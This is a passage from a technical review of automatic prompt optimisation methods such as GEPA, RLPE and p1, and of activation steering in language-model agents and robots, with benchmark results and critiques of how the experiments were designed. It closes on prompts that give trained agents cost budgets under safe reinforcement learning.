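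Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly affect its score. *promptolution* (Zehle, Heiß and colleagues, 2025) gives two prompts that ask Llama-3.3-70B to solve a school mathematics problem in steps and put the answer between markers. One scored 37.6% and the other 53.8%. Searching for better wording can therefore raise scores, but a single hand-written prompt is a poor baseline, because an optimiser that beat the first prompt by 16 points would have done no better than a person who tried the second.

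### Tuning vectors instead of words

*Soft prompt tuning* leaves out the words of a prompt and directly adjusts the vectors that the language model processes in their place. Li and Liang published one version in 2021 and Lester and colleagues published another. In the simpler version, by Lester and colleagues, the program places a few new vectors, P, in front of the input and adjusts them to minimise

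L(P) = −Σ log p(y | P, x)

over a set of examples with inputs x and desired outputs y. The program follows the gradient of this loss and changes only P. Twenty vectors of 4,096 numbers each give 81,920 adjustable numbers, which is tiny compared with the billions of weights in a large model. Li and Liang's version adds trained vectors at every layer instead of only at the input.

The tuned vectors need not correspond to any words, so nobody can read them, check them for unwanted instructions or edit one clause. They also work only with the model they were tuned for, because another model may use vectors of a different length, and even if the lengths match, the same numbers represent something different in it. Calculating the gradient requires access to the model's weights, which companies do not provide for most of their best models. Text avoids all three problems, and Zehle and colleagues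 built their software around text prompts because people can interpret them and any language model can use them.

### Searching over text

An optimiser cannot adjust a sentence by small amounts as it can a vector, so it has to try different versions. Most methods repeat four steps.

1. *Propose.* A language model writes one or more new prompts.
2. *Score.* The program runs the agent with each prompt on a set of examples and measures the results.
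3. *Criticise.* A language model reads the failures and describes what the prompt should have said.
4. *Select.* The program decides which prompts to keep and revise further.

Methods differ mainly in the third and fourth steps. OPRO skips the criticism and shows the language model earlier prompts with their scores. EvoPrompt combines and mutates prompts, as in biological evolution. TextGrad uses written criticism in place of a gradient. MIPROv2 searches for both instructions and worked examples to include in the prompt.

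### One cycle of GEPA

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) combines detailed criticism with an unusual selection rule. One of its test systems answers questions that require several documents. The system searches, summarises what it finds, and then writes a second query to find what is missing. The starting prompt for the second query is a single line: "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query."

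Before the first cycle, the program splits the training examples into a feedback set and a selection set, then scores the starting system on the selection set. Each cycle works as follows.

1. The program picks an existing version of the system to revise.
2. It picks one of the system's prompts, taking each in turn.
3. It runs the system on a few examples from the feedback set and records the inputs, reasoning and outputs. The scoring function returns a number and, where possible, an explanation, such as an error message or a list of missing documents.
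4. A language model reads the current prompt, the records and the explanations, works out which instructions led to the failures, and writes a new prompt.
5. The program runs the revised system on the same few examples. If the average score has not improved, it discards the revision.
6. Otherwise, it scores the revision on the whole selection set and adds it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, the program returns the version with the best average on the selection set.

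The selection rule in the first step keeps any version that is the best at something, even if its average score is poor. Suppose the pool contains three versions and the selection set four examples.

| Version | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

Version B does at least as well as A on every example, so the program drops A. Version C has the same average as A but solves an example that B does not, so the program keeps it. B is among the best on three examples and C on one, so the program revises B with probability ¾ and C with probability ¼. A greedy method would always revise B and might never use what C does differently. In a test on four tasks, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best version and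 5.1 for revising the best four.

The one-line prompt for the second search query became a page of advice. The new prompt explains that the first search usually covers only one of the things the question mentions, and warns against paraphrasing the question. It also gives examples, such as searching for the population of the whole Madeira archipelago when the first document covers only one parish.

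### GEPA against other optimisers and reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six tasks. HotpotQA and HoVer require a system to find and combine documents. IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions about its output. PUPA tests whether a system can delegate work to an outside model without revealing private information. The other two are sets of maths problems. The reinforcement-learning method was GRPO, which has the model attempt each problem several times and changes its weights to favour the better attempts. The table shows percentage scores for Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

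| Task | Starting prompt | MIPROv2 | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 55.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 47.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 36.2 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 81.6 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 20.0 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 46.6 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 47.8 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA had the best average score and used about 3,900 attempts per task, compared with 24,000 for GRPO. Its largest gains came on the two tasks that involve searching for documents, where the starting prompt left out much that a person could have explained. It gained less than two points on IFBench, and GRPO did better on the AIME competition problems. The result shows that a good prompt can improve a small model more than a limited amount of reinforcement learning does, but not which would do better with more training.

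GEPA also beat its competitors on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, raising the average score from 53.0 to 65.2, compared with 59.1 for TextGrad and 58.7 for MIPROv2. Prompts that GEPA had optimised for Qwen3 8B averaged 62.0 when used unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini, so they kept most of their benefit in a different model, which soft prompts cannot do.

All of these gains are relative to simple starting prompts. Nobody studied the failed searches and wrote better instructions by hand, so the experiments do not show that GEPA beats a skilled person. Other simple baselines can also be hard to beat. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *P3* that GPT-3.5 scored 81.4% on school mathematics with four worked examples in its prompt, and 81.1% with either TextGrad or an optimiser from the DSPy software library. TextGrad did better on harder science questions, scoring 55.0% against 49.5%.

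### Agents that act over many steps

Most of these tasks involve one answer or a short fixed sequence of model calls. Optimising prompts is harder for an agent that chooses dozens of actions, because a failure may result from a much earlier decision. *GEPA*-style optimisation can still help if feedback from the environment shows what went wrong. *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents* (2026) optimised prompts for agents in five game tasks, such as picking up an object or placing it next to another. The table shows mean success rates with the best variant of the optimiser.

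| Agent | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Guided starting prompt | 65.5% | 79.2% |
| Plain starting prompt | 59.8% | 62.2% |
| BALROG agent | 29.3% | 49.0% |

The weakest agent improved most, but a weaker start did not always lead to a larger gain. The guided prompt started out better than the plain one and gained much more, which suggests that human guidance and automatic search can complement each other. On tasks where an agent already succeeded nearly every time, the optimiser accepted few changes or none.

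Much of the improvement may come from PutNext, the hardest of the five tasks, where success rose from 8.3% to 72.5% in the best configuration. That gain alone would raise the mean over the five tasks by about 13 points. Reporting the best variant also somewhat overstates the optimiser's benefit, since a user would have to choose a variant in advance.

Optimising a prompt may not require repeated trials. *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026) describes a method where an ordinary coding agent reads a fixed collection of trajectories once and writes a file of instructions, at a cost of about $1.60. The method uses no new trials or validation set, yet the paper reports that it consistently matched or outperformed leading search methods on four agent benchmarks. If this result is right, much of the benefit of optimisation comes from reading the failures carefully. People can do that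 too, although paying them to read a whole collection of trajectories would usually cost more.

### Training a model to write prompts

GEPA's revisions come from a general-purpose language model with no specific training in writing them. In *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model, the *advisor*, to write prompts for a separate *task model*, whose weights stay frozen. Training repeats three steps.

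1. The advisor reads ten records, each with a question, the task model's answer and a mark for whether the answer was correct.
2. It writes a single prompt for all questions of that kind.
3. The task model answers the ten questions again with the new prompt. The share it gets right is the advisor's reward, and GRPO adjusts the advisor's weights.

The full procedure generates 12,800 prompts and tests each on ten questions, so the task model must produce roughly 128,000 answers or more. After training, the advisor needs only ten records to write a prompt, and it does not have to run again when the task model is in use.

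The main task model was gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The competing prompt writers included two leading commercial models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which received the same records and instructions. GEPA and TextGrad used GPT-5.6 Sol to write their revisions. Singhal and colleagues trained a separate advisor for each of three benchmarks: Enigmata (puzzles), BBEH (varied reasoning problems) and PlanBench (plans for stacking blocks). They did not train any advisor on the fourth benchmark, JustLogic. The table gives the task model's accuracy in per cent. Some figures for the bare and untrained prompts were calculated from the reported gains.

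| Source of the prompt | Enigmata | BBEH | PlanBench | JustLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question or standard wording | 34.8 | 15.3 | 5.2 | 48.4 |
| Advisor before training | 40.3 | 19.7 | 22.3 | 50.0 |
| Advisor after training | 51.6 | 27.5 | 46.6 | 53.0–54.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.4 | 22.2 | 58.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.8 | 23.0 | 43.5 | 59.6 |
| TextGrad | Below trained advisor | Below trained advisor | 51.5 | 58.4 |
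| GEPA | Below trained advisor | Below trained advisor | 50.8 | 65.5 |

The trained advisor did best on two of the benchmarks it had trained on, although it was much smaller than the commercial models. It scored below both optimisers on PlanBench. On the unfamiliar benchmark, training brought only modest gains, and GEPA scored at least 11 points higher than the advisor.

The advisor also had mixed results with new task models, even though its input included records of those models' failures. On Enigmata, its prompts raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b, a larger model from the same family, by an average of 12.3 points and that of GPT-5 nano by an average of 1.2 points. Three other models lost between 1.7 and 3.4 points.

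Some of the gain may come from making the task model think for longer. Singhal and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b at its low reasoning setting and chose benchmarks on which a higher setting improved accuracy considerably. One of the advisor's prompts includes instructions not to guess, to write out every step, and not to reduce effort. A user could get part of the same effect by raising the setting. All the benchmarks also require only a single response, and Singhal and colleagues leave agents that act over many steps to future work.

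### Why a search may find nothing

An optimiser can only improve a prompt if it can tell good prompts from bad ones. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, explain many failures by separating real differences between prompts from luck. Suppose the program tries N prompts on one question, samples M answers with each, and measures the share that are correct. If prompt n has a true success rate of pₙ, and p̄ is the average of these rates, the expected variance of the measured scores is

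(N − 1)/N² × Σ pₙ(1 − pₙ)/M + 1/N × Σ (pₙ − p̄)²

The first term is noise, which shrinks as the program samples more answers. The second is the signal, which depends on how much the prompts really differ.

With two prompts whose true success rates are 40% and 60%, the signal is 0.01 and the noise is 0.12/M, so the program needs 12 answers per prompt just to bring the noise down to the level of the signal. If the rates are 10% and 90%, the signal is 0.16 and the noise is 0.045/M, so even one answer per prompt gives a useful indication.

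Adding more questions reduces noise but can also cancel out the differences between prompts. Suppose the first prompt solves one question 80% of the time and another 20%, while the second prompt does the reverse. The prompts differ clearly on each question, but both average 50% over the pair, so the program has no basis for choosing between them. Gao and colleagues found this pattern in the AIME problems, where different prompts worked better on different problems. On IFBench, by contrast, a prompt that helped with one question tended to help with the others.

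Their method, p1, therefore trains on fewer questions. It measures how a sample of prompts performs on each question, subtracts the estimated noise, and keeps the few questions on which performance differs most between prompts. Reinforcement learning then trains a 4-billion-parameter model to write better prompts for a frozen copy of itself. The table shows results after training on problems from the 2024 AIME competition.

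| Method | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 47.0% | 54.4% |
| GEPA, all 30 problems | 46.9% | 54.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, all 30 problems | 47.2% | 54.6% |
| p1, four problems | 48.2% | 55.7% |
| p1, one pair of problems | 54.0% | 62.2% |
| p1, another pair | 50.1% | 57.2% |

Neither GEPA nor reinforcement learning on all the problems improved the score. Agrawal and colleagues had found that GEPA gained 4.7 points on AIME 2025 with Qwen3 8B and 10 points with GPT-4.1 Mini, so its success on the same test seems to depend heavily on the model and set-up. A good pair of problems made a real difference, but the two pairs in the table were four or five points apart, and a user would not know beforehand which was better. With a smaller 1.7-billion-parameter model, the best pair gained only 1.4 points on AIME 2025.

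### When the score rises and performance does not

Training on very few questions makes it easy to *overfit*, which means improving on the training questions without improving on new ones. p1 overfit on IFBench, where the signal was already strong. The first row of the table uses all 64 training questions, and the other rows use smaller groups that p1 selected.

| Training questions | Gain in training score | IFBench test score |
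|---|---|---|
| 64 | 15 points | 39.5% |
| 16 | 18 points | 37.4% |
| 4 | 25 points | 35.7% |
| 1 | 38 points | 35.4% |

The model scored 35.0% without any optimisation, so the prompt with the largest gain in training had almost no effect on the test. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) describes a similar case on AIME problems, in which an agent added mathematical advice to a prompt. The training score rose from 60% to 66.7%, but the score on separate problems fell slightly, from 51.1% to 50.2%. The agent then spent the rest of the run removing material from the prompt, which it could do only because it had separate problems to check against.

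Detailed feedback may encourage overfitting. Gao and colleagues found that a GEPA prompt for competition mathematics contained advice on unit-length line segments between two axes, which would help with very few problems. The best p1 prompt gave only general instructions, such as writing down dead ends and doubts. Including details did help in the document searches, where advice about looking for a wider region applies to many questions.

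*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) analysed prompts from several optimisers and found that a prompt's advantage on one benchmark often disappeared on another benchmark or with a different model. Edits that made a prompt more complex tended to go with worse results on mathematics and on questions that require several facts, and instructions to work step by step with better results on logical tasks. The study is observational, so other differences between the prompts may explain some of these patterns.

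Readable prompts can also have unpredictable effects. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's score so that the optimiser searched for prompts that lowered performance but still described the task correctly. One such prompt included the facts that honey never spoils and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. With this prompt, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of an answer. A reviewer might have found the trivia odd but probably would not have predicted the drop in accuracy.

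### What teams use in practice

Few teams with working agents use prompt optimisers, despite the gains reported in research papers. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed practitioners between July and October 2025 and interviewed 20 teams. Of 53 respondents who described how they wrote the prompts for an agent in production or a pilot, 34% wrote them by hand, 45% wrote drafts by hand and improved them with a language model, and 9% used an optimiser. Only one of the 20 interviewed teams had explored automatic optimisation.

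The interviewed teams wanted methods that they could control, understand and change quickly. Pan and colleagues speculate that optimisers also require extra engineering work. They found that 15 of the 20 teams had no set of test cases with expected answers, which may be a more basic obstacle. These teams relied on user feedback, expert opinion and comparisons between live versions. An optimiser that needs hundreds of scores cannot easily use such feedback, especially when the consequences take time to appear. An insurance agent's mistake, for example, may go unnoticed until it causes a financial loss.

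The survey shows what people did, but it did not compare the performance of agents with hand-written and optimised prompts. The 9% figure represents only about five of 53 respondents. The sample came largely from the researchers' professional networks and from events linked to the University of California, Berkeley, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. The figures may also be out of date, since GEPA appeared only in July 2025. Hostility to optimisers is unlikely to explain the low figure, because the survey shares several authors with the GEPA paper.

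The middle category also makes the two approaches harder to distinguish. A person who shows a chatbot some failures, asks for a better prompt and tests the result runs the same loop as an optimiser, but with fewer repetitions and more judgement about what to keep.

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts at the bank Nubank revise the prompts of its customer-support agents by hand. The bank instead uses GEPA for the prompts of a *judge*, a language model that checks conversations for particular faults. Three analysts labelled example conversations and explained their decisions, which gave GEPA a clear score and detailed feedback. The table shows how accurately the judge matched the analysts' labels on four checks.

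| Check | Always the more common label | Short hand-written prompt | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to reissue a card | 51.1% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Verification of customer input | 77.8% | 68.9% | 88.9% |
| Use of delivery data | 56.6% | 58.1% | 73.0% |
| Concise response | 51.1% | 74.0% | 76.9% |

GEPA improved results on every check, with gains of 15 to 20 points where the hand-written prompt did worst. The second result rests on a test set of only about 27 examples (30% of 90). The hand-written prompts were also brief first attempts, while GEPA used the analysts' explanations and ran for about 500 iterations.

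People could sometimes correct an agent's behaviour precisely by editing its prompt by hand, without any prompt search. When Nubank replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5, its card-delivery agent stopped looking up customer information before replying, because the new model followed instructions more literally. The team fixed the problem by adding one instruction to use the tools first. Later versions of this agent scored 37 points higher on customer satisfaction than the first, but they also had new tools and procedures, so the improvement cannot be credited to the prompts alone.

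### When an optimiser is worth using

Prompt optimisation has succeeded most clearly when the score reflects what the user wants and the starting prompt leaves out useful information. Nubank's judge and GEPA's document searches meet both conditions. Results are much less consistent when the model already has the information it needs, as in competition mathematics, and optimisation can improve little when an agent already succeeds nearly every time.

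The number of examples matters less than whether they reveal a difference between prompts. Two well-chosen problems were enough for p1 on one test but far too few on another. Gupta and colleagues consider a few hundred good labels enough for a judge. The user also needs separate examples to check the final prompt, because choosing by training score alone would have favoured the worst p1 prompts on IFBench.

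None of these experiments gave an expert the same examples, time and number of trials as an optimiser. The RLPE results indirectly suggest what a fair comparison might find, because GPT-5.6 Sol wrote prompts both on its own and as part of GEPA. On its own, it wrote each prompt in one attempt, and these prompts averaged 43.5% on PlanBench and 59.6% on JustLogic. Within GEPA, it could revise its prompts repeatedly and keep the one that scored best on validation questions, which raised the results to 50.8% and 65.5%. Repeated testing and selection therefore appear to add six or seven points when the writer is the same. An expert who could test as many versions might gain a similar amount, so part of the advantage that papers attribute to optimisers may come from comparing a tested prompt with an untested one.

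## What happens to the prompt inside the model

Prompt optimisers score a prompt only by the behaviour that follows it. When the behaviour is wrong, the prompt may have had too little effect on the model's internal activations, as with the ignored advantage labels and instructions in earlier sections. Or the activations may contain all the information needed for a good choice, but the model bases its choice on something else. In that case a better prompt may not help, but changing the activations directly might.

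### A return request in a one-layer model

*Decision Transformer Interpretability* (Bloom, 2023) analyzes the internals of a very small return-conditioned transformer. The agent moves around a walled grid by turning left, turning right or stepping forward. It earns up to 1 point for reaching the goal square, and less the longer it takes. If it walks into a wall or a randomly moving obstacle, it loses 1 point and the episode ends.

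The transformer has a single layer with two attention heads and a small feed-forward network. It receives only the current return request and the current view. It predicts the action from the view's token, so the request can influence the action only if an attention head moves information from the request's token to the view's token. Different requests switched different behaviours on and off.

| Return requested | Avoids walls | Avoids obstacles | Avoids the goal |
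|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.90 | Yes | Yes | No |

Requests between these levels worked less well. A request for 0.3 led to returns closer to 0.8, probably because returns near 0.8 were far more common in the training data.

To find out which components carried each behaviour, Bloom replaced their outputs one at a time with an average value.

- Without one attention head, an agent asked for −1 walked into the goal when it approached from above, although this earns a positive reward.
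- Without the other head, an agent asked for 0.9 walked into obstacles.
- Without the feed-forward network, an agent asked for −1 approached the goal from the left.

Avoiding the goal therefore has no single mechanism in this model, since different components matter for different directions of approach.

Bloom explains obstacle avoidance more fully than any other behaviour. The model represents the return request as a fixed vector multiplied by the requested number. This vector favours stepping forward, and more strongly for higher requests. When the square ahead is empty, the obstacle-avoiding head attends more to the request, which makes stepping forward more likely. When the square is occupied, the head attends more to the view, which makes stepping forward less likely.

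Other behaviours came from the way Bloom had encoded the view. Each square has one number for its object and another for its colour. The object number is 6 for an obstacle and 8 for the goal, so the network receives an obstacle as three quarters of a goal. For the square directly ahead, the model had learned to multiply the object number by 0.27 and the colour number by −0.742. The sum is that square's contribution to the model's preference for stepping forward over turning right.

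| Square ahead | Object number | Colour number | Push towards stepping forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | −3.17 |
| Obstacle | 6 | 2 | 0.14 |
| Goal | 8 | 1 | 1.42 |

The strong push away from walls does not depend on the requested return, which may be why an agent asked for a return of −1 never takes the easy option of walking into one. Obstacles produce almost no push, so the model relies on the attention head to avoid them. In early versions, the agent avoided the goal as well as the obstacles, which Bloom attributes to the encoding. He fixed this by training more often on the last step of each episode. A user who saw only the behaviour might have kept requesting higher returns, although the fault was in how the scene was encoded.

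Bloom calls the analysis a proof of concept, not rigorous evidence. He removed parts of the standard architecture and chose training settings to make the model easier to interpret. He sees no strong reason to expect behaviours to be as neatly localised in larger models.

His next model, MemoryDT, was much harder to explain. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* describes its task, in which the agent sees a ball or a key, walks down a corridor and must turn towards the matching object. The model has three layers and a memory of nine time steps. When asked for 0.9, the agent goes to the matching object, and when asked for 0, it goes to the other one.

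In one of the four possible layouts, however, the model does not strongly favour turning either way when prompted with 0.9. If it always takes its most probable action, it turns back to look at the first object again and then succeeds. When prompted with 0 in the same place, it turns towards the wrong object with a probability of 88%. The model evidently has the information to tell the two objects apart, but uses it more decisively when prompted to fail. Bloom could not explain this and wrote that he did not yet understand the model. He later reported, in *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, finding directions in the model's activations that represent particular features and affect its behaviour. He considered the basic results "pretty solid" but was less sure how they relate to language models.

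### Represented value and chosen actions

*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan et al., 2026) looked for a similar gap in language-model agents. It tested two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on two tasks. In the first, the agent crosses a 5-by-5 grid with hidden obstacles. It can see only the neighbouring squares, but its prompt contains a map of everything seen so far. In the second, WebShop, the agent searches a simulated online shop for a product that fits a written request and earns a reward between 0 and 1. All three agents could have done much better, and in the grid they often moved back and forth between the same squares.

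Luo and colleagues measured how good each possible action was. For the grid, they used the shortest remaining distance to the goal, treating unseen squares as free. For the shop, they let the agent continue 40 times after clicking on a product and averaged the final rewards. They then trained a *probe*, a simple linear formula that predicts which action is better from the model's activations before it responds.

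The probe was often right when the agent was wrong. In the grid, only the probe was right at 34% to 58% of decision points, depending on the model, and only the agent was right at less than 2%. In the shop, the figures were 40% to 44% and 8% to 13%. The agents picked the better product only about half the time.

The researchers trained the probe on correct answers, so its success shows that the activations contain enough information to identify the better action, but not that the model computes and uses that answer. The evidence from the grid is stronger than the evidence from the shop. In the grid, the probe remained accurate even when a known obstacle forced a detour and the straight-line direction was wrong. In the shop, matching the words of the request to the products was already a good guide to the better action.

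### Changing the value that the model represents

If the activations contain the right ranking, strengthening it might improve the agent's choices. The obvious method is to push the activations in the direction the probe associates with higher value. Luo and colleagues found that the smallest push that changed the probe's output had little effect on the agent's preferences. Larger pushes worked at some layers, but not consistently across tasks.

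For example, suppose the activations consist of two numbers and the probe reads only the first. When the value of an action rises by 1, the activations typically change by (1, 3), and the layers that choose the action respond mainly to the second number. Steering along the probe's direction adds (1, 0), which changes the probe's reading but barely affects the choice, whereas adding (1, 3) would change both the reading and the choice.

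The alternative, *Natural Value Transport*, learns the full change from examples. Let Δvᵢ be the difference in value between the two sides of a comparison and Δhᵢ the difference in activations. The method finds the matrix B that minimises

Σ wᵢ ‖Δhᵢ − BΔvᵢ‖² + λ‖B‖²

where wᵢ is the weight of each comparison and λ discourages large entries in B. To raise the value of one action relative to another by δv, the program adds αBδv to the activations, with α setting the strength.

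Each comparison in the shop is between two products on the same page, while each comparison in the grid is between two prompts that differ only in whether one square is marked free or blocked. The grid intervention therefore imitates the internal effect of editing the prompt. It may also carry information about the obstacle itself, since Luo and colleagues do not assume that value is the only thing that changes between the two prompts.

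The experiment compared Natural Value Transport with three controls of the same size: a push in the probe's direction, a push in a random direction, and a scrambled version of the method. Each was measured by how much it raised the log-odds of the favoured action per unit of α. Natural Value Transport had its most consistent effects in the later layers. Neither the random nor the scrambled push reliably reproduced this pattern, so the direction of the change matters as well as its size.

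Finally, they used the probe to choose a preferred action and Natural Value Transport to push the agent towards it while it worked.

| Task | Model | Without steering | With steering | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, success rate | Qwen2.5-7B | 14% | 30% | 24.2% |
| Grid, success rate | GPT-OSS-20B | 58% | 64% | 16.9% |
| Grid, success rate | Qwen2.5-32B | 59% | 68% | 37.3% |
| Shop, average reward | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.473 | 0.501 | 42.3% |
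| Shop, average reward | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.417 | 0.458 | 16.5% |
| Shop, average reward | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.358 | 0.452 | 55.1% |

Every result improved, but most gains were modest. The grid test used only 100 maps, so the gain for GPT-OSS-20B was six more successes. In the grid, the program also replaced moves off the edge or into known obstacles with the best valid move. If only the steered runs had this correction, it could account for part of the gain. In the shop, steering changed 42% of the smaller Qwen model's decisions but raised its reward by only 0.028. The probe ranks about 80% of product pairs correctly, so some of those changes probably made the decisions worse.

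These experiments compare steered agents only with unsteered ones, so they do not show that steering is better than prompting. One alternative would be to add the probe's recommendation to the prompt as text, and an even simpler one would be to carry out the recommended action directly. In the grid, the probe ranked the best move first at about 98% of decision points or more, so following it would probably have worked better than steering. Luo and colleagues avoided this because they wanted to study how the model's own representations affect its choices.

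### Naming a colour or steering towards it

Robot researchers have compared the two approaches more directly, but their terminology can mislead. In several robot papers, a *value vector* has nothing to do with reward or with the value function V(s). It is a column of a weight matrix in one of the model's feed-forward networks. The network's output is a weighted sum of these columns,

output = Σ zⱼ vⱼ

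where vⱼ is column j and zⱼ is how active it is for the current input. Researchers can calculate which words each column makes more likely. If the top words for a column include "red" and "crimson", they can increase its activity in the hope of directing the robot towards red objects.

Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) compared prompting with steering in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, using π₀.₅ on a real robot arm facing a cluster of red chips and a cluster of yellow ones. In the prompt condition, they named the colour to approach in the instruction and did not change the model's activations. In the steering condition, the instruction was just "Approach the chips", and they strengthened six value vectors associated with one colour. A control condition used six random vectors. Each condition had 10 attempts, with the positions of the two clusters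 balanced.

Each attempt's score was the arm's closest distance to the yellow cluster minus its closest distance to the red cluster. Naming the colour gave a clearer preference for it than steering did. Steering gave more variable results, which overlapped with those from random vectors, and did not consistently move the arm towards the intended colour.

The conditions favoured the prompt. Jin and colleagues had fine-tuned this policy on the two colour instructions, using layouts in which it had to look for the named colour, so, unlike in the familiar scenes described earlier, it could not infer the task from the image alone. They also tested only one steering strength. The experiment shows that a trained instruction can beat one simple steering method, but not how steering would compare when the policy ignores its instruction, which is when an alternative to prompting would be most useful.

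The location of the intervention may also have mattered. The value vectors were in the vision-language part of π₀.₅, which affects the robot's movements only through the action expert. In simulation, Jin and colleagues studied both parts with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that re-expresses activations as features, only a few of which are active at a time. Switching off any one of the selected features in the vision-language part hardly affected average success, which stayed between 94% and 97%. Switching off a highly ranked feature in the action expert reduced it from 96.4% to between 0 and 15%, depending on layer and ranking method.

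The action expert is easier to influence but also easier to disrupt. When Jin and colleagues gradually weakened its features in simulation, the success rate changed abruptly over a narrow range of strengths. They therefore limited the strengths they tried on the real robot, where a badly chosen setting could cause large and dangerous movements. Weakening selected features in a late layer of the action expert moved the arm further from the chips named in the instruction. So the features affect how well the robot follows its prompt, but weakening them did not give reliable control over which colour the robot approached.

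Steering showed more promise for adjusting how the robot carried out a task. In two simulated tasks, multiplying one feature by 1.5 made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm and 7.2 cm higher on average, and every attempt still succeeded. A written instruction may work poorly for this if the training data never describe lifting height, though Jin and colleagues did not test one. But the right feature is hard to find, and one of the two successful features came from their random sample rather than from any of their rankings.

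### Steering a robot to reason before it moves

Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, steered models that guide a robot through buildings from written directions. They fixed the activity of value vectors associated with movement words. Favouring "left" over "right" increased left turns by 7.8% and reduced right turns by 3.0%. Favouring "forward" over "turn" reduced left turns by 19.3% but right turns by only 0.8%. The model produces arrow symbols, not these words, so the effects suggest that it still uses the language concepts from its original training, but the test covered only five episodes.

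Their main experiment used a different method on AwareVLN, a navigation model that sometimes writes out its reasoning before choosing a move. It did so in 12% of decisions with its usual camera, but in only 3% with the lower, wide-angle camera on their robot. To restore the reasoning, they calculated the difference between the average activations when the model reasons and when it acts immediately,

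d = mean(h when reasoning) − mean(h when acting)

and added αd to the activations at the first word of the output. With the new camera, the share of decisions with written reasoning rose to 20% at α = 0.5, 55% at α = 1, 90% at α = 2 and 100% at α = 4. A random vector never raised it above 3%.

They then tested the vector on a real robot in eight scenes. The robot began without steering, and the program switched on the vector when an operator saw that the robot had gone wrong or got stuck in a loop. Success rose from 16 of 43 trials (37.2%) to 32 of 43 (74.4%).

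The second figure counts the original successes plus the failures that steering rescued, so the steered robot had an extra chance. Makowski and colleagues did not give failed attempts a second chance without steering, which might have rescued some of them. They also did not test a written instruction to reason before moving, the most obvious prompt to compare with the vector. Their result shows that steering can restore a useful behaviour after a camera change, without retraining. The result also depended on a person noticing each failure, and they leave automatic detection to future work.

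### Comparisons in language models

Language models are cheaper to test than robots, so researchers can compare many more ways of controlling them. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, tests methods for steering a model's responses, for example towards a given concept. Its best-known result is that even simple methods steer better than sparse autoencoders, which many researchers had thought promising because their features are supposed to be interpretable.

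Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this result understates what sparse autoencoders can do. They selected and labelled the features with a supervised procedure and came close to the benchmark's reference score for low-rank adaptation, the form of fine-tuning described earlier. Part of the original gap therefore seems to have come from choosing the wrong features, a problem Jin and colleagues also encountered. But coming close to fine-tuning does not show that steering works as well as a written prompt.

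Even where steering works, it is less convenient than prompting. Like soft prompt tuning, it requires access to the model's internals, and it usually needs labelled examples of the behaviour. *VSPO* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) removes the need for access during use by steering the model only during training. For each behaviour, such as expressing more confidence or explaining things at an expert level, the method builds a vector from 200 pairs of contrasting responses. The model then answers questions with the vector applied at several strengths, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that are correct and show more of the behaviour. The training updates apply to the model without the vector, so it learns to show the behaviour without being prompted.

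## Using prompts to keep trained agents within limits

A prompt, unlike steering, needs no access to a model's internals, so an operator could use one to limit an agent after training. For example, the operator could tell a robot how many safety violations it may commit in each episode.

Whether a prompt keeps a trained agent within limits depends on whether the policy follows it, whether the limited quantity is the one people care about, and who can set the prompt. Suppose an operator limits a robot to 20 violations. The robot may still commit 45, it may do damage that isn't counted as a violation, or someone else may raise the limit to 200. Better training can make the robot stay within its limit, but it cannot fix a poor definition of a violation or control who can change the limit.

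### Adding a cost to the request

In *safe reinforcement learning*, the agent receives a cost as well as a reward at each step. The usual aim is to earn as much reward as possible while the average total cost stays within a limit, κ:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ κ

Most offline methods fix the cost limit κ before training, so a new limit requires a new policy. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) puts the limit in the prompt instead. The model, CDT, adds a cost-to-go token to every step of the Decision Transformer's sequence. The test loop subtracts costs from this token's value, just as it subtracts rewards from the target return. Unlike the avoid-region prompts described earlier, which name particular places, a cost budget covers anything the designers chose to count.

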